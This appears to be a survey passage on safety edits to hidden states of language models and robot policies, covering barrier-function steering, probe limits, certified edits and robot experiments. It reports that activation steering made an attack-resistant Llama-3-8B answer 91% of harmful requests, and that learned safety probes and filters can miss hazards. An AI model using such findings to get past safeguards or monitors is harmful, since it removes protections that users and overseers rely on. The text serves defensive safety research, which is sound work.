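LiSeCo has a probe at each layer of the language model. Ideally the program would choose all the edits together, since each edit changes what the later layers receive. That problem has no closed-form solution, and solving it numerically would slow down every token, so Cheng and colleagues solve each layer separately. Every reading still ends up within its limit, because the program corrects whatever state arrives at that layer. This gives up only the guarantee that the edits are the smallest possible in total.

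Their tests show that a probe's score can differ widely from a judgement of the text. They trained the probes on online comments that people had labelled toxic or nontoxic, and average accuracy on held-out comments was between 86% and 90%, depending on the model. When three models wrote text with the edits switched on, the probe scores stayed below p, as the theorem requires. But for two of the three models, a separate toxicity classifier labelled a larger share of the text toxic than p allowed. The correlation between the probes' scores and the classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, and the Pythia result could be due to chance.

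Cheng and colleagues conclude that the probes learned the meaning of toxicity only approximately. The classifier may also be partly responsible, since it was trained on Twitter posts and makes mistakes. Buurmeijer and colleagues later applied the same formula to robot policies.

### Planning an edit across layers

At each layer, LiSeCo adjusts its edit to the effects of earlier edits, but it does not account for how that edit will affect later layers. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) account for these later effects in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They treat each layer as approximately linear near a typical hidden state, so a small change δ going into layer k comes out as about A_k δ, where A_k is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives.

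This lets them use the linear quadratic regulator, a control method from 1960. It finds the commands that minimise a weighted total of squared errors and squared command sizes. Here the commands are edits:

u_k = (β*_k − v_k·z_k) K_k v_k

In this formula, z_k is the hidden state at layer k, and v_k is a direction that represents a property such as toxicity. The researchers find v_k by averaging the hidden states from two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The product v_k·z_k measures how strongly the property is present, and β*_k is the target strength. The matrix K_k adjusts the edit to account for how later layers will change it. A program computes K_k in advance, working back from the last layer.

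Computing K_k in advance makes sense only if A_k is similar across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 such matrices at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was only about 0.5 even for prompts about a single concept.

Their theorem limits how far the hidden state can move from a reference path. The limit depends on the initial deviation and the approximation error that each layer adds, both of which later layers shrink or amplify. Suppose each layer, with its edit, multiplies a deviation by 0.8 and adds an error of at most 0.1. An initial deviation of 1 is then at most 0.55 after ten layers. If each layer instead multiplies deviations by 1.1, the limit after ten layers is 4.2, which is too loose to be useful. A corollary gives the same kind of limit for the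 strength of the property.

Calculating the limit for a real model requires knowing how sharply each layer curves away from its linear approximation. Skifstad and colleagues estimated this by taking the largest value in a set of samples. With these estimates, the limit held at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. This supports the theory but does not certify the model, because an untried prompt could produce a larger value. Even an exact limit would apply only to the strength of a direction in the hidden state, which is a linear reading like LiSeCo's.

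### Barriers learned from examples

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between safe and unsafe states. In BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues instead use small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries. Each network b_k turns a hidden state into one number. Training pushes every b_k to be zero or more for safe states, and at least one b_k to be clearly negative for each unsafe state. For each language model, about 2.75 million labelled hidden states came from just 320 harmful behaviours, so the examples are less varied than their number suggests.

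BarrierSteer then applies the control-barrier condition to the way the hidden state changes from one token to the next. Let h_t be the state the model has just computed and h_{t−1} the state at the previous token. If every barrier is zero or more at h_t, the program leaves the state alone. Otherwise it treats the difference h_t − h_{t−1} as the proposed command, and finds the closest change u that satisfies

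∇b(h_t)·u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0

The edited state is h′_t = h_{t−1} + u. Choosing u means solving the same quadratic program that a filter solves for a moving machine, with the hidden state in place of the machine's position.

With several barriers the program first merges them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + e^(−κb₂(h)) + …)

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. With four barriers and κ = 100, B is at most 0.014 below the smallest b_k, so the merged barrier is slightly stricter than necessary. A single barrier also has a closed-form solution, so the program does not have to run an optimizer at every token.

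Tran and colleagues prove that the edited change satisfies the barrier condition for B. If the hidden state moves as their model assumes, a state inside the learned safe set stays inside, and the violation for a state outside falls at each step to at most e^(−α) times its previous value.

An edit can satisfy the theorem and still leave the hidden state unsafe. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, the barrier is b(h) = h, and the gain α is 0.01, the value in the main tests. The previous state was −0.5 and the model now proposes −0.6. The condition becomes u − 0.006 ≥ 0, where u is the change from the previous state, so the smallest permitted change is 0.006 and the edited state is −0.494. The edit reverses the direction of movement, as the theorem requires, but the model still picks its next token from an unsafe state. If the model then proposed no further change, each edit would reduce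 the violation by 1%, and halving it would take about 69 tokens.

If the previous state had been +0.05, the same edit would have given a safe state of 0.056. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting state, and a hostile prompt may make that state unsafe before the model writes its first word. A gain of 1 would have moved the state from −0.5 to +0.1 in one step, but Tran and colleagues found that high gains make a model less useful. With a higher gain, the cart approached the wall faster, but BarrierSteer acts only on states that are already outside the safe set, so a higher gain brings them back faster.

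The theorem also assumes that the state moves by exactly the change u. A cart keeps the position a motor has moved it to, but a transformer computes a new hidden state for each token. BarrierSteer edits the state at layer 20, which affects only later layers, so the edit can influence the next token's state at layer 20 only by changing which token the model picks. Tran and colleagues call this assumption a one-step approximation, and their program checks the barriers again at every token. They also say that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text. In their tests, even the low gain greatly reduced attack success rates, a result that does not follow from the theorem alone.

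### Treating a transformer's depth as time

Time can also be measured by layer instead of by position in the text. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) models the calculation of one new token as a smooth motion from the first layer to the last. This is an idealization, because real layers work in separate steps.

They put the barrier on the last token's hidden state, because the model uses that state to choose what comes next:

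h = γ − s(y_last)

Here s is the toxicity score of the text with the predicted token added, and γ is the highest acceptable score. The controller steers only the first token, and the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, carries the effect to the last.

This creates the same difficulty as the cart's inertia, because steering the first token changes how fast the last token is moving, but not immediately where it is. The researchers therefore define a second function, h₁ = dh/dt + α(h), and require that dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁(h₁), where α₁ is a function of the same kind as α. If h and h₁ both start at zero or more, h never falls below zero.

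The theorem gives two conditions under which a suitable command always exists. The toxicity score must not be flat at or just beyond the edge of the safe set, because a flat score would give the controller no direction to push in. The first token must also be able to push the last one in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that this second condition holds for almost every choice of attention weights, so their result covers any sufficiently smooth toxicity score that meets the first condition. They leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments. Developers would also have to change the standard architecture to make the first token steerable.

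A calculation can satisfy this theorem while staying extremely close to the toxicity threshold, where a small error could carry it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require a minimum margin ε. They use a penalty such as

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε))

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. Their controller brings the penalty down towards its value at a chosen target clearance. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is smaller. With a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3, for example, a calculation that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2.

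The method needs a smooth score, which many toxicity classifiers do not provide, so engineers may have to train a smooth substitute. The margin can absorb errors in the score, including those the substitute introduces. If the substitute's score never differs from the original by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. Engineers would still have to show that the difference is at most 0.03 for every possible state.

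Singh and colleagues also clarify that "almost every choice of weights" applies to each state separately. The weights that fail at any one state form a negligible set, but that set can differ from state to state. A particular trained model could therefore fail at some state, so engineers would have to check its weights over the whole region in which they want the guarantee. The theorem also requires that if the prompt starts close to the margin, its clearance is already increasing. It allows edits of any size and assumes that the controller updates them continuously.

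Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each moving around a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier barrier method. No run crossed the threshold, but two came within the 0.1 margin. The researchers suspect this happened because the simulation runs in separate time steps, which the continuous-time proof does not cover. Keeping the extra distance took more than 50 times as much control effort as the earlier method used. When an adversary disturbed the controller, 18% of runs crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the earlier method. At twice the disturbance, 65% and 78% crossed. The researchers limit their guarantee to the idealized model and the toxicity score, and claim nothing about language models in actual use.

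### Edited states that no prompt can produce

Most of what developers know about a model comes from running it on prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt can put a model into the same hidden state as an edit does.

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of hidden states. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a steering vector to one of them is very unlikely to produce exactly another.

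The researchers treat the squared distance between an edited state and a state that some prompt produces as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series at that point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The researchers show that it is not zero everywhere, so the probability of an exact match is zero for a model with randomly initialized weights. An earlier result about training extends this to trained models.

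The proof covers random steering vectors and the common kind that developers compute by subtracting one average state from another. Someone could deliberately choose a vector that makes the edited state match a natural one at one token, but the edited and natural states would almost surely differ at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matches in three small models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary states but always failed at the first token with steered states. When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

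The researchers conclude that if a model misbehaves when someone edits its hidden states, that does not mean a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. The difference can be large. A version of Llama-3-8B specially trained to resist attacks gave no harmful answers when the researchers forced each reply to begin with the word "Here", but steering its hidden states succeeded on 91% of harmful requests.

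Good behavior on a million ordinary prompts doesn't show how a model's later layers will respond to a state changed by a safety edit. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues measured probe accuracy on unedited states, which doesn't show how accurate a probe will be on edited ones. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests with the edit switched on, at the strength they intend to use, and judge the result with something other than the probe that guided the edit. LiSeCo changes the state until its probe gives an acceptable reading, so an acceptable reading afterwards is not independent evidence of safety.

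However, the theorem should not cause too much alarm, because it concerns only exact equality. Even a push of one billionth would create a state that no prompt can produce, yet it would barely change the model's output. The practical effect of an edit depends on how far the edited state is from natural ones and how the later layers respond. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also ignores the rounding that real computers do, although an experiment on a model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

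### Proofs that reach the network's output

In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove, for a network with two skills, that an edit removes one and preserves the other for every input in a continuous region. The edits include switching off chosen neurons and adding a steering vector. Each edit is the same for all inputs, so they can build it into the network's weights before starting the proof.

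One of the networks' skills is telling whether a sequence contains more opening quotation marks than closing ones. For simple networks, the edited network can be translated into exact arithmetic, and an automatic solver can then search for an input on which the removed skill still works. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the removal is proved. For one small transformer, the proof covers every possible token sequence, even with a small amount of noise in the numbers that represent each token.

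The exact method soon becomes too slow as models grow. That transformer has two attention heads and represents each token with 8 numbers. A version with one head and 12 numbers per token exceeded the five-minute limit once the researchers allowed noise. By comparison, Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest language model in BarrierSteer's main tests, uses 1,536 numbers per token.

For a more standard transformer, with two layers and 64 numbers per token, Uddin and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the output. This method cannot prove a false claim, but it may fail to prove a true one. They used it to certify removal of the skill for noise of up to 0.0091 in each number. A deliberate attack first succeeded at 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two. Both figures are far smaller than the effect of an ordinary change to a prompt, since even the smallest possible swap of one token for another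 moves the numbers by 2.94, about 324 times the certified amount.

They also prove that testing alone cannot give this kind of guarantee. Any finite set of test inputs leaves gaps, and the removed skill can survive in a narrow spike within one of them. They built an example that passed 40,401 tests, but the solver still found an input on which the skill worked. Ordinary training produced the same problem in 3 of 160 small networks, where the skill survived on fewer than 1.5 inputs in a million. A random user would rarely find such an input, but an attacker would search for one. The theorem applies to tests that follow a fixed procedure and see only the network's outputs, so it does not rule out statistical guarantees from random testing.

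Steering did worse than switching off neurons. The researchers could switch off neurons that served only the unwanted skill without affecting the other skill, but steering with the difference between two average states affected both. In one small network, stronger steering reduced the noise the preserved skill could tolerate from 0.0996 to 0.0656. In a transformer, no steering strength removed the unwanted skill while preserving the other. These results come from tiny models and fixed steering vectors, so they may not apply to methods that adapt each edit to the current state.

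The proofs also apply only to skills that can be defined exactly, such as counting quotation marks. No program can decide with certainty whether a paragraph is manipulative. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real models may have no exact definition, and describe their work as a proof of concept.

### How the assumptions compare with those of overrides

Some of the assumptions behind proofs about overrides are easier to meet with edits than with overrides. The computer already holds every number in a hidden state, so nobody has to estimate that state from camera images.

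Constraints also conflict less often than they do for a cart caught between a wall and a forklift, because a hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions to move in. The constraints from two linear probes can be incompatible only if the probes' weights point in exactly opposite directions, so some edit almost always satisfies both. That edit may still be bad, because the formula doesn't limit its size. When Cheng and colleagues tried a fixed steering vector for comparison, the model produced a long string of repeated nonsense syllables on one prompt.

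Engineers also know a neural network's equations exactly, unlike an aircraft's. But the equations are too large and too nonlinear to analyse in full, so researchers have to simplify them, as the linear and continuous-time methods do, or work with very small networks. To prove something about a robot's surroundings or a user's reaction, they also need a model of the world outside the network, as they would for an override.

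The greatest weakness of edits is that the score may not match the hazard. An engineer can measure a distance sensor's largest error and allow for it, but nobody has a comparable limit for a toxicity probe. An accuracy of 90% is an average over a set of comments, and the probe may be badly wrong about any particular sentence. An override that relies on a learned detector has the same weakness, but for hazards such as a wall or a water level, an override can usually use a physical measurement instead.

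Overrides lose much of this advantage when the output is text. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) puts a barrier filter on a language model's predicted tokens, but the filter depends on a separate evaluation model to judge the text. Einbinder and colleagues' value filter depends on a probe. A proof about harmful text therefore rests on a learned score, whether the mechanism edits hidden states or filters tokens.

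Token filters are still easier to test in one respect. Any text that a filter permits could also be a prompt, so the filter leaves the model in states that prompts can produce. Developers can use ordinary prompts to examine those states, but not the states that an edit creates.

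## Experiments with robots

Keeping a probe's reading in range does not guarantee that a robot arm will move as intended, so researchers have to test edits on robots. Buurmeijer and colleagues compared edits with overrides on the same VLA model, π0.5.

### Limiting how high a robot lifts

The researchers compared the methods in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks on a tabletop. While carrying an object, the arm had to lift it either no more than 10 cm or at least 20 cm. They ran each method 100 times, ten times on each of ten tasks, and counted how often the arm stayed within the limit and how often it finished the task.

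The researchers' hidden-state edit used LiSeCo's formula to keep a probe's reading in range. They compared it with two overrides. Action clipping changed commands that would have broken the limit. Rejection sampling drew several action chunks from the policy and carried out one that satisfied the limit, or the least bad one if none did. They also tried prompting and an earlier kind of edit, value-vector steering, which sets chosen neurons to a fixed strength.

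The hidden-state edit kept the arm within the limits much more often, and task success stayed high. Clipping also worked well, as the researchers expected for a limit on height. It needed tuning only for the 20 cm limit. The arm can rise only a little in one control step, so they added a 4 cm margin to start the correction early enough.

Rejection sampling met each limit in fewer than 10% of runs, even when the researchers raised the number of samples from 5 to 100. This is probably because the method can only choose among motions the policy already tends to produce. Value vectors met the 10 cm limit in about 74% of runs and the 20 cm limit in none. Prompting made little difference.

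The edit made each of the policy's computations take about 1% longer. Rejection sampling added 16% with 5 samples and 583% with 100, so with 100 samples a computation that normally takes 50 milliseconds would take about 340 milliseconds.

These results give little reason to prefer the edit when an engineer can state the limit as a height, because clipping also works and needs no probe or labelled examples.

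### Choosing a grasp or an object

Buurmeijer and colleagues then tested constraints that are harder to state as numbers. They simulated the wine-bottle task, with 100 runs, and used a real robot for the other three, with 50 runs for each method. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot did what the researchers preferred.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified policy | Prompting | Value vectors | Hidden-state edit |
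|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but the robot still grasped the mug by the rim, with a finger in the coffee, in 26% of runs. Even with a perfect score in 50 runs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. For the blender and the oven, the researchers checked only which object the robot handled, not whether it completed the task.

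The probes were trained on runs of the unmodified policy. The results therefore show what an edit can do when developers have labelled examples of the task, but provide little evidence about unfamiliar settings, such as a new kitchen. Probes are also better at reading a robot's current position than at predicting its next movement. Across four VLA models, linear probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but much less of the variation in its next movement. For movements, the share explained was roughly a third lower on recordings of real robots than on simulated data.

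The edit did better than prompting and value vectors in this experiment. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test clipping or an override with an object detector on these tasks, so the experiment does not show that edits do better than overrides when a constraint depends on meaning.

### A filter that finds its own obstacles

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an override called AEGIS, which uses learned models to identify what a CBF filter should avoid. AEGIS gives the robot's instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which answers in text, and prompts it to name the one object most likely to get in the robot's way. An object detector then finds that object in the image.

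Two depth cameras record the object as a cloud of 3D points. The program discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely noise, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The filter's barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids.

Hu and colleagues chose a gain of 10 per second, and the robot receives 20 commands a second, so the gap to a stationary obstacle can shrink by at most half with each command. The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per command, about 1/47 of the time the policy needs.

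The AEGIS paper tests its method by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the arm's path. This benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 32 scenarios, with 50 runs in each. Any movement of an obstacle counts as a collision, but a run can still succeed after a collision.

| Policy | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.13% | 22.81% |
| π0.5 | 18.69% | 50.88% |
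| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.85% | 68.13% |

The filter also helped the robot complete some tasks, because collisions had been ruining many of them. A toppled obstacle could fall onto the object the robot was supposed to pick up. When an obstacle stood next to a milk carton, for example, π0.5 put the milk in the basket in 74% of runs with AEGIS and in none without it. Task success fell in 5 of the 32 scenarios, most sharply from 62% to 48%. One cause of failure was that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data.

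Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the vision-language model names the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. About 22% of runs still had a collision. The model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector sometimes marked the wrong region, and the noise removal could leave the ellipsoid too small. With such errors, AEGIS can keep the measured gap above zero while the real gap closes, as with the cart whose sensor read 0.3 m too far. Other parts of the arm, which the proof doesn't cover, could also hit things.

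Hu and colleagues do not say how many collisions each problem caused. Later researchers avoided the question of perception by using information that a simulator provides but a robot in a real kitchen would not have. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) uses the obstacles' positions, and *VLPSA* (2026) uses the identity of the obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that gets its guidance from the policy's own attention layers.

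*VLPSA* also notes that a single ellipsoid around a hollow or curved object covers a lot of empty space, which can leave the filter with hardly any permitted commands. Its method protects the whole arm and any object the arm is holding.

In the SafeLIBERO experiments, Hu and colleagues also locked the gripper's orientation for every policy, so the robot could move its hand but not turn it. They expect that allowing rotation would help the robot complete more tasks, because it could then reach through narrow gaps.

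### Weakening dangerous concepts

AEGIS would let a robot put a can of petrol on a lit stove, as long as the gripper didn't hit anything. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) edit hidden states to guard against dangers of this kind. They argue that a robot can do only a limited number of things, so a fairly short list of concepts should cover most of the dangerous actions.

To build the list, the researchers had a vision-language model name the objects in a robot's training images. For each of 128 concepts, a language model wrote about 40 instructions, such as "Carry the gasoline container from the storage shed to the garage." They ran these instructions through the robot's policy and recorded the hidden states at the last layer. Each concept's entry in the dictionary is the direction in which its hidden states varied most. The language model also gave each concept a harm weight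 w between 0 and 1.

While the robot runs, the program approximates the hidden state x as a combination of a few dictionary directions:

x ≈ z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

Here u_i is the direction for concept i, and z_i measures how strongly the concept is present. The program then adds up the danger:

s = w₁|z₁| + w₂|z₂| + …

If s is above 0.85, the program picks the eight concepts that contribute most to s and removes 60% of each from the hidden state. It leaves the rest of the state unchanged, including any part that the dictionary can't represent.

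Suppose "gasoline" has a weight of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, "stove" has a weight of 0.4 and a strength of 0.5, and "bowl" has a weight of zero. The score is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92, which triggers the edit. The edit lowers the strength of "gasoline" to 0.32 and the strength of "stove" to 0.2, and leaves "bowl" unchanged.

Wen and colleagues tested this on LIBERO tasks with a hazard written into the instruction, such as putting a "poisoned" mug on a plate. The edit reduced the attack success rate from 84.7% to 7.8% for OpenVLA and from 86.3% to 9.1% for π0.5. A safety warning in the prompt reduced the rates only to 41.2% and 44.5%. On harmless tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 78.6% to 75.8% with the edit and to 67.4% with the warning.

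They also tested vision-language models that plan a robot's actions, using prompts designed to trick the models into dangerous behaviour. On one set of attacks, the edit reduced the attacks' success rate from 73.8% to 6.3% for Llama-3.2-Vision and from 29.5% to 5.4% for Qwen2-VL.

The concepts seem fairly specific. When the researchers weakened a single concept, such as "knife" or "bleach bottle", unsafe behaviour on related tasks fell by an average of 57 percentage points, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by only 1.4 points.

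In another test, they gave every concept the same weight, so that the program treated "bowl" as just as dangerous as "gasoline". The attack success rate on the hazardous LIBERO tasks was only 8.4%, close to the 7.8% with the proper weights, so some of the protection may come from disturbing whatever the robot is trying to do. The proper weights did help the robot stay useful. On IS-Bench, a benchmark of longer household tasks, the planning model completed 59.2% of tasks with the proper weights and 52.1% with equal ones.

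The safety results on IS-Bench are hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues report that 59.2% of tasks reached their goal, and that 72.5% both reached their goal and met every safety condition that applied. The second figure cannot be larger than the first if both are shares of the same tasks. They may have calculated the two figures over different sets of tasks, but they do not state this in their definitions.

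The method's effectiveness also depends on how well the dictionary covers the hazards in the task. With a planning model on the hazardous LIBERO tasks, a dictionary built for those tasks reduced attack success from 73.4% to 10.9%, while one built for IS-Bench reduced it only to 27.6%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss new hazards and does not address perception failures or unexpected physical contact.

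### Do output filters act too late?

Wen and colleagues justify editing hidden states partly by arguing that output checks "act too late for embodied settings". The checks they cite for this claim screen or rewrite the text responses of vision-language models. A filter such as AEGIS instead sits between the policy and the motors and changes each command before the arm moves.

SAFE-Dict acts only slightly earlier, editing a VLA model's final hidden state immediately before the policy turns it into an action. Both mechanisms therefore act after the policy has done most of its computation and before the robot carries out the action.

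The experiments don't settle the matter either, because Wen and colleagues did not compare their edit, SAFE-Dict, with any filter on motor commands. Their closest comparison was with PARDEN, a defence that asks a language model to repeat its own output and uses the result to detect harmful text. On a set of attacks against a robot's planning model, PARDEN reduced the attack success rate from 50.3% to 27.2%, and SAFE-Dict reduced it to 19.5%. SAFE-Dict also ran faster, but PARDEN still stopped many of the attacks.

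The results for the hazardous LIBERO tasks also do not show whether an edit leads the policy to a useful alternative, as proponents hope. They show how often the robot carried out the dangerous instruction, but not what it did otherwise.

### Edits that come too late in the network

An edit can also come too late. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) looked for the point at which OpenVLA's goal becomes fixed. They used ten LIBERO tasks set in the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

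The first experiment tested whether the robot obeys prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. With ordinary instructions, it completed the task in 78% of runs, so adding "not" had no detectable effect. The model did encode the word, because a probe at an early layer distinguished "not" from a harmless extra word every time. But a probe for the robot's goal gave much the same reading for an instruction and its negation.

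The researchers had fine-tuned the model on ten instructions, none with a negation, so a model with broader training might do better. They conclude that a system built on such a model should enforce prohibitions by some means other than the instruction.

They then used activation patching to find where the model holds its goal. They ran the model on the same image with two instructions, copied part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and measured how far the first action moved towards the other task. At layer 8, copying the instruction's tokens moved it 94% of the way, while copying the last token of the prompt moved it 4%. From layer 16 onward, the instruction's tokens moved it 18% of the way and the last token moved it 77%. Somewhere between layers 12 and 16, the information that decides the first action moves from the instruction's tokens to the last token of the prompt.

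Next they tried to make the robot switch tasks by editing its hidden states while it was running.

| Edit | Layer | Runs in which the robot did the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added to the instruction's tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, or values copied once before the action | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Values copied at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Values copied at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

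Edits in the middle layers failed because they changed little beyond the first token of OpenVLA's motor command, in which each token sets one part of the movement. Editing the last prompt token at layer 16 moved the first part of the command 95% of the way to the other task's value, but moved the other parts by at most 4%. The model could still attend to the original, unedited instruction when it produced the later tokens.

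Copying values at every action token solves this problem, but it is more useful for research than for safety, because the values come from running the model with the other instruction. A developer who has that instruction could give it to the robot directly.

These results fit with the success of Buurmeijer and colleagues, who add their edit to every input token, including the instruction tokens. But the layer numbers may not apply to π0.5, because its action expert reads from many layers at once. Other attempts to change a robot's goal have been less successful. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering a version of OpenVLA towards or away from a particular mug changed the arm's path and speed, but the robot still went to the same mug first.

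Srivastava and Aqlan also tested whether reading hidden states helps to detect disobedience. They changed the instruction partway through a run and used a probe to judge whether the robot was following the new one. When they compared runs of the same pair of tasks, the probe scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. A detector that saw only the camera image and the instruction scored 0.87, so reading the hidden state gave no detectable advantage.

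These results come from one model in one simulated scene, and most of the editing tests had only 18 runs. A result of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. The combined result of 0 out of 158 is stronger evidence, though it pools several kinds of edit.

### How hard to push

The strength of an edit matters as much as its position. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a fixed edit is too strong. They used value-vector steering on OpenVLA. Each neuron in certain parts of a language model adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, and these vectors can be translated into words. The method finds neurons whose vectors correspond to words such as "up" and sets all of those neurons to the same strength, whatever the robot is doing.

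Without steering, the robot completed 71.4% of tasks across four LIBERO groups. At the highest steering strength, 20, the success rate fell to 27.4% when the researchers tried to make the arm move higher and to 1.8% when they tried to make it move faster. At a strength of 10, the success rate stayed at about 71% for height but fell to about 58% for speed.

The strong edit did not reliably raise the robot's arm as intended. The arm's average height fell slightly in all four groups of tasks. Babu and colleagues point out that this average includes the time the arm spends grasping objects near the table, so they also measured how much the arm rose above a threshold over the whole run. By that measure, the edit raised the arm in two groups and lowered it in the other two. In one example, the robot lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to put the mug into.

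Their solution was to adjust the strength at each step using feedback, as a thermostat does. One version uses a standard formula:

strength = 4 × error + 0.5 × sum of past errors + change in error

The error is the gap between the arm's height and its target, and the program keeps the strength between 0 and 20. If the arm stays 0.5 m below its target, the strength starts at about 2 and rises to about 7 after 20 steps. Another version uses a small controller trained separately for each task, with rewards for both making the desired movement and completing the task.

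Feedback solved the problem of failed tasks. With the formula, the success rate was 71% for height and 72.5% for speed. With the trained controller, it was 73.9% for height and 76.1% for speed. But the robot's behaviour often barely changed. In the group of tasks where the arm moved fastest, its average speed was 17.52 cm/s without steering and 17.64 cm/s with the trained controller. Much of the improvement in success over the strong fixed edit may therefore come from weaker steering.

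A second set of simulated tasks gives better evidence that feedback helps. The trained controller increased average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, and task success rose from 40% to 48.9%. The strong fixed edit reached 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the trained controller, because the researchers rewarded it for completing each task.

A developer also has to decide when an edit should switch on. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports more than 40 trials with a real navigation robot. When the robot got stuck or took a wrong turn without correcting itself, a human operator switched on an edit, and the robot recovered in 59.3% of cases. This shows that an edit developed in simulation can help a real robot, but the operator had to notice the problem first.

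### A barrier inside a motion planner

Feedback can also act on the compressed code that a program uses to plan a whole movement in advance. Ravula and Ramesh (2026) used a simulated seven-jointed arm in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*. A neural network compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into a code of seven numbers, and another network turns the code back into a position. The planner changes the code in small steps until the hand reaches its target.

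Earlier planners of this kind used a classifier to predict collisions and added its warning to the planner's goal. Far from an obstacle, such a classifier gives almost no guidance. Close to one, its warning rises so steeply that the planner can get stuck. Ravula and Ramesh replaced it with a learned barrier function B. Each step from code z to code z′ has to satisfy

B(z′) ≥ (1 − α)B(z)

so the planner can use up at most a fraction α of its safety margin in one step. If a step breaks this rule, the program pushes the new code in the direction that increases B fastest, by roughly the amount needed.

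The researchers scored each plan with a separate geometric simulator, which checked for collisions exactly. A plan succeeded if the hand finished within 10 mm of its target and the arm hit nothing. With one fixed obstacle, the barrier succeeded in 75.6% of 500 scenarios, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions of the classifier. When they trained the barrier on four possible obstacle positions, its success rate rose to 83.8%.

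The choice of α had a large effect. With α = 0, the program corrected about 91% of steps, and the hand reached its target in only 56.4% of scenarios. With α = 1, it reached the target in 99%, but only 58.4% of plans were free of collisions. The best results with the fixed obstacle came at α = 0.2.

In the most realistic test, with obstacles of random size and position, the barrier succeeded in at most 33% of scenarios. The researchers' own copy of the older classifier-based planner had succeeded in 70.5% under similar conditions. They had trained the barrier on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles, which did not prepare it well for the codes it was given in use. Many of those codes were already unsafe. If B is −0.28 and α is 0.05, the rule requires only that B rise to −0.266, which leaves the arm in a collision. BarrierSteer has the same weakness when a language model's hidden state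 starts outside the safe set.

Even with the fixed obstacle, 18% of plans at the best setting included a collision. Ravula and Ramesh give two reasons why a correction can fail. First, the formula for its size approximates B as a straight slope, which is accurate only for small steps. Second, the network that turns codes into arm positions is highly nonlinear, so a step that looks safe in the code can produce an unsafe movement. The planner finishes its path before the arm moves, so a geometric check like the one they used for scoring could reject unsafe plans in time if the robot knows where the obstacle is.

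## Experiments with language models

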